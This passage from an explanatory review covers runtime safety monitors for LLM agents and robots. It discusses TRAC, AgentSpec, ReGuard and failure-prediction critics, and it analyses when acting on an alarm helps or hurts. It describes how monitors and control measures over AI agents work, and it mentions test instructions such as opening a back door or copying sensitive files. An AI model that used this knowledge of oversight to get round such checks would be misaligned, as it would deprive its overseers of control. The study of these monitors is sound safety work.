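The algorithm also doesn't estimate the risk again after the replacement. If the agent reads the reminder and ships anyway, the command goes through. The loop therefore doesn't enforce the inequality in the definition of an intervening monitor, although resampling can enforce it through the way it selects an output. A more careful version would estimate the risk after both the proposed output and the substitute, and would keep the original or call a clerk if the substitute's estimated risk was no lower. With ten continuations of three steps, this takes 60 calls instead of 30 at a step where the monitor intervenes. It takes 90 if the monitor also draws new continuations for the original, to remove the bias that comes from acting only after an alarm.

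### TRAC's results

Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times in each of the three text environments, with a horizon of three steps. The agents read the rules at every step.

In Trucks, an agent had to deliver five packages under 15 rules. The strictest rule allowed packages only in the area nearest the truck's door, where a package blocks access to everything behind it, so the agent had to carry one package at a time to comply. In TextWorld, the agent had to find four or five ingredients, cut them, prepare a meal and eat it. In ScienceWorld, it had to mix paint. One rule forbade it to pick up, pour or dunk the yellow paint, so if it needed green, it had to pour the blue paint into the yellow.

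Some of these rules can conflict. In ScienceWorld, an agent that opens a door must go through it at the next step, but it must never enter the bedroom. Once it opens the bedroom door, it will break one of these rules, so the monitor has to act before then. TRAC can miss this because it estimates the risk for each rule separately. If the agent is 80% likely to open the bedroom door and would then go through it half the time, each rule has a risk of 0.4, but the risk of breaking one of them is 0.8. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 for each rule would not act.

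For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three methods reduced the violation rate, though not necessarily all three. The reductions varied in size between models and environments, and Alamdari and colleagues give the rates only in a graph, with 95% confidence intervals. They call the reductions significant in the 2026 abstract, but in the 2025 workshop abstract they claimed only that the methods "can reduce" violation rates.

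Improvement under at least one of three methods can easily happen by chance. If none of the methods had any effect, the baseline and the three methods would be equally likely to have the lowest average, so at least one method would beat the baseline 75% of the time. Luck alone would produce an improvement in all nine combinations about 8% of the time, so a pure fluke is unlikely. However, a shop has to choose one method before it knows which will work with its agent, and the method that looked best in 40 runs will usually have done so partly by luck. The shop would need to test its choice on new orders.

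More seriously, the experiment compares the interventions only with doing nothing. It doesn't include an agent that gets a reminder at every step, or one that always picks the best of five outputs. The results therefore don't show how much of the benefit comes from the forecasts and how much from the interventions themselves. If constant reminders worked just as well, the shop could skip the 30 simulated calls per step.

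Alamdari and colleagues chose models that could follow instructions but still broke rules fairly often. Frequent violations make it possible to detect an improvement with fewer runs. By the usual statistical standards, showing that a method halves a 40% failure rate takes about 80 runs per method, while showing the same for a 2% rate takes about 2,300. But the results don't show how much a monitor would help a stronger agent, which has fewer violations to prevent. The world-model checks in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* did help a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B.

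Task performance, measured by packages delivered or progress on the recipe or the paint, did not fall significantly. But a small sample can miss a real loss. If rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average rewards of two sets of 40 runs could differ by 0.13 by chance, so a loss of 0.1 might go unnoticed.

### Fixed rules instead of forecasts

Where a violation is visible in the proposed action, a monitor can do without forecasts altogether. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules of this kind. A rule names an event, a condition to check when that event occurs, and a response. The shop's payment rule might look like this:

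```
rule @hold_unpaid_order
trigger Ship
check !payment_confirmed
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before the agent's shipping command runs, AgentSpec uses a short program to check the condition. If no confirmation exists, it asks a person whether to proceed. AgentSpec also has three other responses. `stop` ends the run. `invoke_action` carries out an action the shop defined in advance, such as another query to the payment provider. `llm_self_examine` tells the model that it is about to break a rule and has it plan a new action, which is close to constraint-guided prompting.

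Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted about 10 or 25 seconds. This is much faster than simulating possible futures, but if the monitor asks a person or the model a question, it has to wait for the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a programming agent with 750 risky instructions, such as copying sensitive files or opening a back door into the computer. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. Of the 89 not flagged, 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent had not written the faulty code it was asked for. Without those 58, the rules flagged 91%, which fits the paper's headline figure of more than 90%.

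The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they seemed harmless. So about 17% of the alarms were false, even on instructions chosen to be dangerous. The test contained no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't show how often AgentSpec would interrupt normal work.

The test with a household robot included safe tasks as well as ten categories of dangerous instructions, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. The robot completed up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category without AgentSpec, and none with it. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Assuming AgentSpec didn't make any failed tasks succeed, it prevented about one in thirteen of the safe tasks the robot would otherwise have completed. The rule about pouring permits only listed objects, such as houseplants, so a safe task can fail if its object isn't on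 the list.

Cars running the Apollo driving software obeyed the law every time in eight traffic scenarios when AgentSpec was active. The rules came from FixDrive, the project that also supplied the scenarios. The test therefore shows that AgentSpec can carry out good rules, but it didn't test whether a company could write them for situations it hasn't yet met.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules, which is the hard part. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight traffic scenarios. For the robot, the abstract gives a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71%. Recall is the share of risky cases that the rules catch, so a user should expect them to stop closer to 71% of risky cases, although a later passage gives that share as 95.6%.

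Some of o1's restrictions were too broad and others too narrow. Asked to prevent harmful pouring, it banned all pouring, including watering plants. For sensitive files, it tended to protect only the ones named in its examples. To prevent collisions, it made the car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. At the earlier example's deceleration of 5 m/s², the car can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 25 km/h or less.

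### Steering towards recovery

Ending the run protects the laptop, because an upright mug does no damage, but it doesn't protect a moving car. Pandya and colleagues therefore used model substitution in ReGuard, a guardrail they trained in simulators to replace a dangerous action with one from which the car can recover.

To compare actions, ReGuard gives each one a value. Leaving aside chance and a discount used in training, the value of action $a$ in situation $z$ is

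$$Q(z, a) = \min\bigl\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z', a')\bigr\},$$

where $\ell(s')$ is the distance to failure after the action, and $z'$ is the situation the action leads to. The value is thus the closest the car will come to failure if it does this now and drives as safely as possible afterwards.

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle. Going straight leaves six metres to spare at the next step but makes a collision unavoidable later, so its value is negative. Steering left leaves five metres at the next step, but the gap never falls below four metres, so steering left has a value of four. A monitor that compared only the gaps at the next step would choose going straight.

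ReGuard allows the driving model's action if the action's value is positive and otherwise substitutes its own. If ReGuard always picked the action with the highest value, the substitute's value could never be lower than the original's, so the substitution would necessarily satisfy a version of the inequality that uses these values instead of probabilities. When ReGuard writes text, however, it combines the values with an ordinary language model's word scores to keep its sentences coherent, so it may not choose the safest option. The accuracy of the values also depends on the training, and ReGuard tends to overestimate its ability to recover.

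In the experiment with a simulated driver, where ReGuard could only give advice, Pandya and colleagues compared giving advice only after an alarm with giving it at every step. The TRAC study lacks this comparison.

| Driver | Advice | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listens to any advice | None | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| Listens to any advice | After an alarm | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Listens to any advice | At every step | 84.9% | 15.1% |
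| Listens only if it sounds urgent | None | 26.4% | 67.8% |
| Listens only if it sounds urgent | After an alarm | 41.6% | 57.1% |
| Listens only if it sounds urgent | At every step | 53.3% | 46.5% |

If the trips were comparable, constant advice worked better with both drivers than advice given only after an alarm. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of constant advice, because the researchers supplied the correct steering action each time, and correct advice can do little harm. There is more reason to limit advice to alarms when the monitor is sometimes wrong.

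Much of the benefit also came from that supplied answer. When the same small model advised at every step without safety training, the willing driver reached the goal on 82.4% of trips, so the training added only 2.5 percentage points. The training added about ten points with the driver who had to be convinced, where the wording mattered more.

The willing driver's results also show why failures alone are a poor measure. Advice after an alarm reduced failures by 29 percentage points but raised successes by only 19. With the advice, about one trip in ten neither failed nor reached the goal, compared with almost none without it.

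### What each study counted

The three systems were each tested against a different idea of what a violation is.

| Test | What counted as a violation | What the monitor did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC, text environments | Breaking a stated rule, whether or not it did any harm | Redrew, reminded or substituted | Fewer violations with at least one method in every combination |
| AgentSpec, programming | Proposing code that matched a risk rule | Held the program for inspection | Flagged 333 of 422 programs, of which inspectors let 58 run |
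| AgentSpec, household robot | Completing a dangerous instruction | Ended the run | None completed, down from as many as 79% in a category |
| AgentSpec, driving | Breaking a traffic law or getting stuck | Changed how the car drove | No violations in eight scenarios |
| ReGuard, advice to a willing driver | Hitting an obstacle or leaving the road | Advised after an alarm | Failed trips fell from 54.7% to 25.4% |

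These definitions favour different monitors. In the robot test, the user asks for the dangerous outcome, so a monitor succeeds by making the robot fail, and a robot too clumsy to follow the instruction looks safe even when there is no monitor. Without AgentSpec, the robot already completed none of the instructions in the liquid and spill damage category. In ReGuard's driving test, the user wants to arrive, so a monitor can't succeed just by stopping the agent. Some of TRAC's rules have nothing to do with harm, such as the rule against looking around a room twice in a row. Its Trucks rules also overlap, so loading one package into the third area of the truck breaks at least two of them.

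Suppose the shop's agent ships the kettle while the payment is pending, and the confirmation arrives an hour later. TRAC would count this as a violation because the agent shipped the kettle before the payment was confirmed. A test that counted only financial losses, as ReGuard's test counted collisions, would not count it. A monitor that held back only shipments like this one would therefore eliminate every violation in TRAC's test but show no benefit in the test of financial losses, even though it delayed the same number of kettles in both.

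## Why can acting on an accurate alarm make outcomes worse?

Some customers will cancel while the monitor holds their kettle orders, even though the agent would have served them properly, and a count of violations leaves out these lost sales. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, counted both the runs a monitor saves from failure and the runs it causes to fail. Their monitor was good at predicting which runs would fail, but when it acted on its predictions, one agent's success rate on a set of questions fell by 26 percentage points.

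### Recoveries and disruptions

A researcher can measure a monitor's effect by running each task twice, once with the monitor acting and once without it. One batch of 100 questions for Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, gave these paired results:

| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without intervention** | 35 | 7 (recovered) |
| **Succeeds without intervention** | 11 (disrupted) | 47 |

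The agent answered 58 of 100 questions correctly on its own and 54 with the monitor. The recovery rate $r$, the share of failing runs that succeed with the intervention, was 7 of 42, or 17%. The disruption rate $d$, the share of successful runs that fail with the intervention, was 11 of 58, or 19%.

Let $p$ be the failure rate without intervention. The success rate is then $1 - p$ without the monitor and $pr + (1-p)(1-d)$ with it, so the monitor changes it by

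$$pr + (1-p)(1-d) - (1-p) = pr - (1-p)d.$$

This is positive only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

For the batch above, the threshold is 53%. The agent failed only 42% of the time, so the monitor's interventions caused more failures than they prevented.

The formula doesn't include AUROC. Accuracy affects the outcome only through $r$ and $d$, which also depend on what the intervention does to a run. The shop's monitor caught 40 of 50 bad orders and raised false alarms on 38 of 950 good ones, a false-alarm rate of 4%. If "bad" now means that the customer never gets a kettle, and acting on an alarm rescues a quarter of the flagged bad orders but ruins half of the flagged good ones, the shop saves 10 orders and loses 19. The share of failed orders then rises from 5% to 5.9%.

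### Eight tests of one critic

Vasudev and colleagues' monitor, which they call a critic, is a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that estimates whether a run will fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 overall, ranging from 0.90 on runs by the agent MiniMax-M2.1 to 0.98 on runs by Qwen-3-8B. Critics with 14 billion parameters did no better.

When the predicted risk reached 0.6, the system either undid the agent's step and had it try again, or left the step in place and appended a warning that the action might lead to failure. The researchers tried both interventions with the critic's raw scores and with recalibrated ones, making four variants. They used three benchmarks: HotPotQA, where the agent has to combine facts from several articles; GAIA, a set of harder research questions for AI assistants; and ALFWorld, a text game about household chores.

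The table shows the variant that did best for each agent. For GLM-4.7 on ALFWorld, it covers only the undo-and-retry variants.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Success with the best variant | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | −26.0 |
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0.0 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | −30.0 |
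| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | −3.3 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | +1.1 |

Only MiniMax's two collapses are clearly real. With 30 GAIA tasks and three runs of each, the researchers could reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more, so the other two agents' losses on GAIA could be due to chance. The 2.8-point gain on ALFWorld is also uncertain. Its p-value is 0.014, but it is the best result from four variants, and the usual correction for that selection requires a p-value of 0.0125 or lower. Vasudev and colleagues themselves treat the gain as evidence of the effect's direction rather than a precise estimate of its size.

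### How a warning spoils a right answer

On HotPotQA, the interventions spoiled only runs in which the agent, left alone, would have answered correctly at its first or second step. When asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen-3-8B had the right answer immediately. The critic raised an alarm, so the agent searched for the answer, and the search set off another alarm. After 18 steps, the agent had used up its allowance without answering. In another run, three interventions changed a correct "1974" to "2004".

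MiniMax was especially prone to such spirals. On HotPotQA, the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Vasudev and colleagues partly blame the recalibration, which cut GLM's interventions from 2.5 to 0.7 per task but hardly changed MiniMax's. That can't be the main reason, because GLM did no worse with undo-and-retry even at 2.5 interventions per task. The two agents seem to react differently to interruption.

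Their paper reports that the interventions disrupted 7.3 of MiniMax's tasks for each one they recovered. If that ratio holds for HotPotQA, a net loss of 26 points means about 4 recoveries and 30 disruptions per 100 questions. Then $r$ is 11%, $d$ is 47%, and MiniMax would have to fail on more than 80% of questions before the monitor helped, but it failed on 36%. An appendix table instead lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax. Those would nearly cancel out, so they can't describe the runs in which its success rate fell by 26 points.

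To find out whether the critic simply chose bad moments, the researchers compared it with cruder rules, using Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA and undo-and-retry.

| When to intervene | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57% |
| When the predicted risk reaches 0.7 | 54% |
| At any step after the fifth | 53% |
| When the predicted risk reaches 0.6 | 51% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49% |
| At random, at half of all steps | 42% |

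The critic did only two points better than random interventions at the same rate. Differences this small mean little, since the same setting, 0.6, scored 54.7% in the main experiment and 51% here. But no rule beat leaving the agent alone, and neither did any other setting the researchers tried between 0.4 and 0.9.

Better wording didn't reliably help either. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation of what might be wrong, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% with the stock warning to 54.0%, still below 57%. MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

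### What a perfect alarm would gain

A perfect critic would intervene only in runs that were going to fail. It would disrupt no successful runs, so $d$ would be zero and the gain would be $pr$. Vasudev and colleagues used their paired runs to estimate this maximum gain on HotPotQA at 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Raising the critic's AUROC from 0.94 to 1 can't produce a larger gain than that. To gain more, a developer would need an intervention that repairs a larger share of the failures it reaches.

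Letting the agent finish two attempts and keeping the better one had a higher ceiling, between 6.7 and 11 points. Reaching that ceiling requires a perfect judge of finished answers, and in small preliminary tests neither the critic nor another language model came close to being one. The method also works only where an extra attempt has no lasting effects, so a shop could use it to draft replies but not to ship orders.

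### A pilot on fifty tasks

Since $r$ and $d$ varied so much between agents, Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring them before switching a monitor on. A developer runs about 50 tasks with and without the intervention and compares the failure rate with the threshold. In their ALFWorld pilot, the recovery rate was 0.12 and the disruption rate 0.56, so the threshold was

$$\frac{0.56}{0.12 + 0.56} \approx 82\%.$$

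The failure rate was 89%, so the test predicted a benefit of about 4.5 points. The intervention spoiled more than half of the runs that would have succeeded, but these were so few that it still helped overall. The full experiment then showed the small gains in the table.

A pilot this small can easily mislead. With a failure rate of 89%, only five or six of 50 tasks succeed without help, so the estimate of $d$ depends on a handful of runs unless the developer repeats each task several times. Vasudev and colleagues also checked the pilot only against more tasks from the same benchmark. They expect estimates to transfer poorly between some kinds of task, such as from question answering to programming.

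The threshold also has to be well below the failure rate to mean much. Suppose the intervention has no effect whatsoever, so that the second run is just another attempt at the task. Some failures will turn into successes by luck, and equally many successes into failures. Then $pr = (1-p)d$, and rearranging gives

$$\frac{d}{r+d} = p.$$

A useless intervention therefore has a threshold equal to the failure rate, and sampling error will put the estimated threshold slightly below that rate about half the time. Wrong answers often become right by chance. If both attempts in the best-of-two estimate for Qwen ran without interruption, about 11 questions in 100 went from wrong to right on the second attempt, more than the seven recoveries in the batch at the start of this section.

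### Hard tasks and bad runs

A monitor can also get a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and assigns a risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second. Of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run, it ranks 81 correctly and one wrongly. The other 18 pairs tie because both runs come from the same task. With ties counting half, the AUROC is 0.90, although the predictor cannot distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task.

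On a collection of 80,000 coding runs, a score of this kind reached 0.945. Monitors that did read the first few steps of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts by the same agent at the same task. They scored higher later in the run and with weaker agents. Across 17 models in another collection, the AUROC within a task was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. So with strong agents, a monitor has fewer failures to repair, and those failures are harder to recognise.

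Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, give a simplified example in which restarting the runs flagged by an accurate monitor gains nothing. A model solves easy issues 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and half of the issues are hard. A monitor that flags every run on a hard issue and no others has an AUROC of 0.90. Of 1,000 runs, 500 are on hard issues, and 50 of those would have succeeded without intervention. If the monitor restarts all 500, 50 still succeed, because the restarts recover 45 runs that would have failed and disrupt 45 that would have succeeded. The 500 restarts cost money but don't increase the number of successes. A retry would usually fix the 50 failures on easy issues, but this monitor never flags them.

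Real monitors seem to have much the same problem. Shi and Assunção found that, for seven recent models, reading the run did not measurably improve predictions based on the issue's difficulty and the model's ability. They also cite a system in which restarting coding agents from scratch after an alarm improved the success rate by only 0.2 points. Retries could help more if an alarm could identify the unlucky runs, since luck accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes when two older models repeated the same issues.

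Stopping a run to save tokens for other tasks is a less demanding use of an alarm, because the agent doesn't have to recover. But Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget and found that stopping after five turns helped only if the monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 with a large budget and 0.93 with a smaller one. Adding their real monitor to a system that chose tasks by difficulty made no clear difference.

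An alarm may correctly identify an error that needs no intervention. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected just over half of them (725) without help, often within a few steps. One agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar instead of the search form, noticed a step later, and went back to the airline's page. Interrupting it would have gained little and might have confused it. These figures are for errors, not failed tasks, though, and a prompt may have saved time on some of the errors that agents eventually corrected.

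### When a failure costs more than a lost task

These studies measure whether agents complete their tasks, not whether they break rules. A wrong answer on HotPotQA harms nobody, so it is fair to weigh one recovery against one disruption. In the shop, an unpaid shipment may cost far more than a cancelled order. If preventing a failure is worth $w$ times as much as completing a task, the intervention pays when $w\,pr > (1-p)d$, or

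$$p > \frac{d}{wr + d}.$$

With the rates from the ALFWorld pilot and $w = 10$, the threshold falls from 82% to

$$\frac{0.56}{10 \times 0.12 + 0.56} \approx 32\%.$$

The shop's monitor that saved 10 orders and lost 19 would also be worth having, because the 10 it saved now count as much as 100 completed orders.

The weight changes the threshold, but the rates still have to be measured, and $r$ may be very different for violations. It is hard to get an agent to find an answer it doesn't know, whereas blocking a command can be enough to stop it from shipping a kettle. The rates can't be calculated from the reductions in violations in text environments, because Alamdari and colleagues didn't report paired outcomes. *AgentGuard* (2026) reported paired outcomes for unsafe actions by a coding agent and found 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects, most of which were harmless work left unfinished.

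### The last point of recovery

Comparing whole runs shows whether a monitor helped, but not whether it acted too late or did the wrong thing. With a simulated robot, researchers can go back to the moment of the alarm and try something else. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this with two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They recorded 1,562 attempts at tabletop tasks, 262 of which failed, and saved the complete state of the simulation every eight or ten steps. They then ran 128,340 alternative continuations, or branches, from the saved states.

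At the start of each branch, the robot either carried on as before or followed a fixed script: it froze, lowered and released whatever it was holding, pulled its arm back, waited for things to settle, and then resumed the task. Either way, it had to succeed within what remained of the original 220 steps.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues call a state recoverable if at least one available intervention $a$ gives the robot a chance of success $Q(s_t, a)$ of at least one half. The recoverability horizon is the last such moment:

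$$H = \max\bigl\{t : \max_a Q(s_t, a) \geq 0.5\bigr\}.$$

They estimated each chance from four branches, and from 16 where the result was close. Their estimate was deliberately cautious, so with four branches, at least three had to succeed.

One of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 66 times on a set of tasks with altered scenes. If the robot could only carry on, 14 of these failures contained a recoverable moment, and the last such moment in each came at a median of step 44. With the script as a second option, the number of recoverable failures rose to 34. Where both options worked at some point, the script usually extended the time for a rescue, by a median of 40 steps. So whether an alarm at step 60 comes too late can depend on what the robot can do in response.

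The script didn't always help. For the other model, $\pi_{0.5}$, it rescued 25 of 55 failures, the same number as carrying on. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, 51 of 87 failures had a moment from which the robot could recover by carrying on, but only 41 had one from which it could recover using the script. A robot that fails because of random noise may just need another try, and the script takes up to 30 of its remaining steps.

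The outcome of an intervention also depends on which model takes over. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put robot models into situations where an earlier attempt had gone wrong. On one of their two platforms, models recovered in 15–20% of the situations they had caused themselves, while other models recovered in 58–70% of the same situations. Selection explains part of this gap, because the situations came from runs the first model had failed. But the result suggests that handing over to a different model can rescue runs that a retry by the same model would not.

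### The break-even false-alarm rate

Acting on an alarm may not be worthwhile even when the state is recoverable. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore assign a penalty to the simplest response, which is to stop the robot, reset the scene and start again. A reset carries a penalty of 1, and each time step adds $c$, chosen so that a typical successful attempt has a total penalty of 0.1. The robot repeats the task until it succeeds, so every failed attempt eventually leads to a reset, with or without a monitor.

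A correct alarm only saves time. If failures last $T_f$ steps and the alarm comes at step $t_d$, it saves $c(T_f - t_d)$. A false alarm at step $t_{fa}$ forces a reset and a new attempt, but saves the rest of an attempt that would have succeeded at step $T_s$. It costs

$$1 + c\,(t_{fa} - T_s) + C,$$

where $C$ is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor. If the monitor catches a share $q$ of failures and raises false alarms on a share $f$ of successes, the savings and the costs balance when

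$$p\,q\,c\,(T_f - t_d) = (1-p)\,f\,\bigl[1 + c\,(t_{fa} - T_s) + C\bigr].$$

Solving for $f$ gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{q\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{1 + c\,(t_{fa} - T_s) + C}.$$

One of the monitors raises an alarm when the robot's hand has stopped making progress. With OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were as follows.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Failure rate $p$ | 13.72% |
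| Share of failures caught $q$ | 87.9% |
| Cost per step $c$ | 0.1/97 ≈ 0.00103 |
| Length of a failure $T_f$ | 220 steps |
| Average step of a correct alarm $t_d$ | 133 |
| Average step of a false alarm $t_{fa}$ | 61.9 |
| When the falsely stopped runs would have succeeded $T_s$ | 116 |
| Cost of completing the task without a monitor $C$ | 0.2972 |

A correct alarm saves 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A false alarm wastes the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, so it cancels the savings from nearly 14 correct alarms. Of 1,000 attempts, 137 fail, and the monitor catches about 121 of those failures, which saves 10.8 resets. About nine false alarms among the 863 successful attempts, a rate of 1.01%, would cancel that saving.

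The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%. At that rate, it raised about 63 false alarms and used 78 resets to save 11. Per completed task, it added 0.0835 resets to a baseline of 0.2972, an increase of 28%. The researchers had used separate data to set its threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but even that rate would have been several times too high.

The result for $\pi_{0.5}$ was similar, with 0.45% allowed and 7.04% observed. Even for an ideal monitor that recognised every failure at the first step, the highest allowable false-alarm rate would be only 2% to 3.3%, depending on the robot model and when the false alarms came.

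### Good detectors, bad decisions

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then compared five kinds of monitor using five standard measures of detection and timing, including three versions of the AUROC. They applied each measure to 15 combinations of monitor and test set, which gave 75 verdicts. In 61 of these, the monitor did better than the measure's reference, which for the AUROC is chance. But there was no combination in which stopping at the alarm was clearly better overall than never intervening. The 75 verdicts overlap heavily, so they aren't 75 independent tests.

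Part of the contrast comes from a flaw in the detection measures. Every failure in the data was a timeout at step 220, so a score that only counted the steps of a finished run had a perfect AUROC of 1. When the researchers compared only the early parts of runs, the AUROC of the no-progress monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637. A plain timer that stopped every run at step 168 nearly broke even.

Changing what an alarm triggered helped more than changing its threshold. Triggering the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, though no monitor became clearly better than having no monitor on the two main test sets. With thresholds chosen to minimise cost, five of eight configurations never raised an alarm.

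Some monitors did help when the robot was less reliable. On the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a monitor that reads the model's internal activations did better than never intervening in three of six evaluations. The improvement was largest where the robot failed 34% of the time. This fits the formula, in which $f^*$ rises with the failure rate, just as the ALFWorld gains fit the condition on $p$.

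These results come from simulation, with only two possible responses and with cost weights that the researchers chose rather than measured. The conclusion about the no-progress monitor held when they increased the weight on time up to fivefold. But a timeout causes no damage, and the cost model credits a correct alarm only with the time it saves. If failures also caused damage, and the alarm always came early enough to prevent it, the same arithmetic would have the monitor with the 7.25% false-alarm rate break even once the damage per failure was weighted at about 0.6 of a reset, which a robot spilling water on a laptop would exceed.

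## What should a monitor estimate in order to decide whether to act?

A break-even rate shows whether acting on alarms improves results on average over many runs. But a monitor must decide about one run at a time, and the right decision can differ between two runs with the same risk of failure.

Suppose two kettle orders each have an 80% chance of failing, meaning the customer doesn't get a kettle on time. In order A, the agent has entered the wrong address, and a clerk who takes over will correct it. In order B, the warehouse has run out of kettles and the lorry bringing more will probably be late, which a clerk can't change. The shop can let the agent continue, hand the order to a clerk, or cancel it and apologise. A kettle delivered on time scores 1, a failed order −1 and a cancelled order 0, and using the clerk subtracts 0.05.

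| Action | Expected value, order A | Expected value, order B |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent continue | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Hand over to a clerk | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | −0.6 − 0.05 = −0.65 |
| Cancel | 0 | 0 |

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that a monitor should estimate the values in such a table and not just the risk. They define the advantage of an intervention $i$ after a history $h$ as

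$$\tau_i(h) = Q_i(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h),$$

where $Q$ is the expected outcome of an action, including its costs. The clerk's advantage is 1.55 for order A and −0.05 for order B. The best decision is to hand over A and cancel B, but a monitor that outputs only "0.8" has to treat them the same way.

If a success counts as 1, a failure as 0 and there is no penalty for acting, the average advantage over a batch of runs is the share of runs the intervention recovers minus the share it disrupts. The advantage breaks this average down by state. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same formula and points out that equally likely errors can differ in how easy they are to undo. An agent that opens the wrong file can usually close it, but an email to the wrong recipient may do permanent harm.

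### When is a risk score enough?

Zhang and colleagues call a score sufficient if some rule could use the score alone to pick the best action in every state. If the only choices are to continue or to intervene, the score needs to show only the sign of the advantage, not its size.

The probability of failure is enough to decide whether to intervene when the intervention is worth the same in every state. In one example, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth −0.5, and calling a checker that always supplies the right answer subtracts 0.1. If the risk of a wrong answer is $p$, continuing is worth $1 - 1.5p$ and checking is worth 0.9, so the monitor should call the checker whenever $p$ is above 1/15. The risk would also be enough in the shop example if the clerk could rescue every order.

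When a score is not sufficient, even the best rule based on it loses some value. For a score $g$, the loss is

$$\text{Gap}(g) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a Q_a(h)\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_a(h) \mid g(h)\bigr]\Bigr].$$

Suppose half of the shop's orders are like A and half are like B. If the monitor could distinguish them, the average order would be worth (0.95 + 0)/2 = 0.475. If it has only the risk estimate, which is 0.8 for both, the best it can do is hand over every order, which is worth (0.95 − 0.65)/2 = 0.15 on average. The difference is 0.325 per order, even though the risk estimate is exactly right for both kinds.

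Recalibrating the score can't close this gap, because it passes every score through the same increasing function $T$. If $T$ turns 0.8 into 0.6, it does so for both orders. Recalibration also keeps scores in the same ranking, so it doesn't help if orders scoring 0.79 and 0.81 need a clerk and one scoring 0.80 should be cancelled. Because $T(g(h)) > T(t)$ exactly when $g(h) > t$, every threshold on the new scores selects the same orders as some threshold on the old ones.

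Calibration is still useful to a shop that calculates its threshold from known costs, as with the 1/15 above, but not to one that chooses its threshold by testing several on past orders.

### Running every action from the same point

Ordinary logs can't be used to measure the advantage directly, because they record only what happened after the action that was taken. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the alternatives as well, a method they call prefix branching. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did much the same with a simulated robot.

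They recorded runs of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in the household game ALFWorld and chose decision points in them. For each point, they replayed the recorded actions and kept the replay only if it matched the original at every step. From there, they tried both letting the agent carry on to the end and handing over to the game's built-in expert planner, which can solve most situations that are still solvable. They didn't need to run the third option, quitting, because its value was fixed at zero. They scored a success as 1 and a failure as −1, then subtracted 0.05 for a handover and 0.01 for each step.

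They normally ran each branch only once. To see how much luck affected the results, they repeated both continuing and handing over five times from 72 of the points. The best action changed at three of these points, mostly where the options were nearly equal.

The outcomes became training data for controllers, simple programs that choose one of the three actions. A controller reads 26 facts about the run so far, such as the step number, the type of action the agent proposes and the agent's stated confidence. It doesn't try anything out during a live run and takes 1.4 milliseconds to decide.

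To compare controllers, the researchers measured regret, the amount by which the chosen action falls short of the best one. For $N$ test points, with $u_a(h_i)$ the result of action $a$ at point $i$, the regret of a controller $\pi$ is

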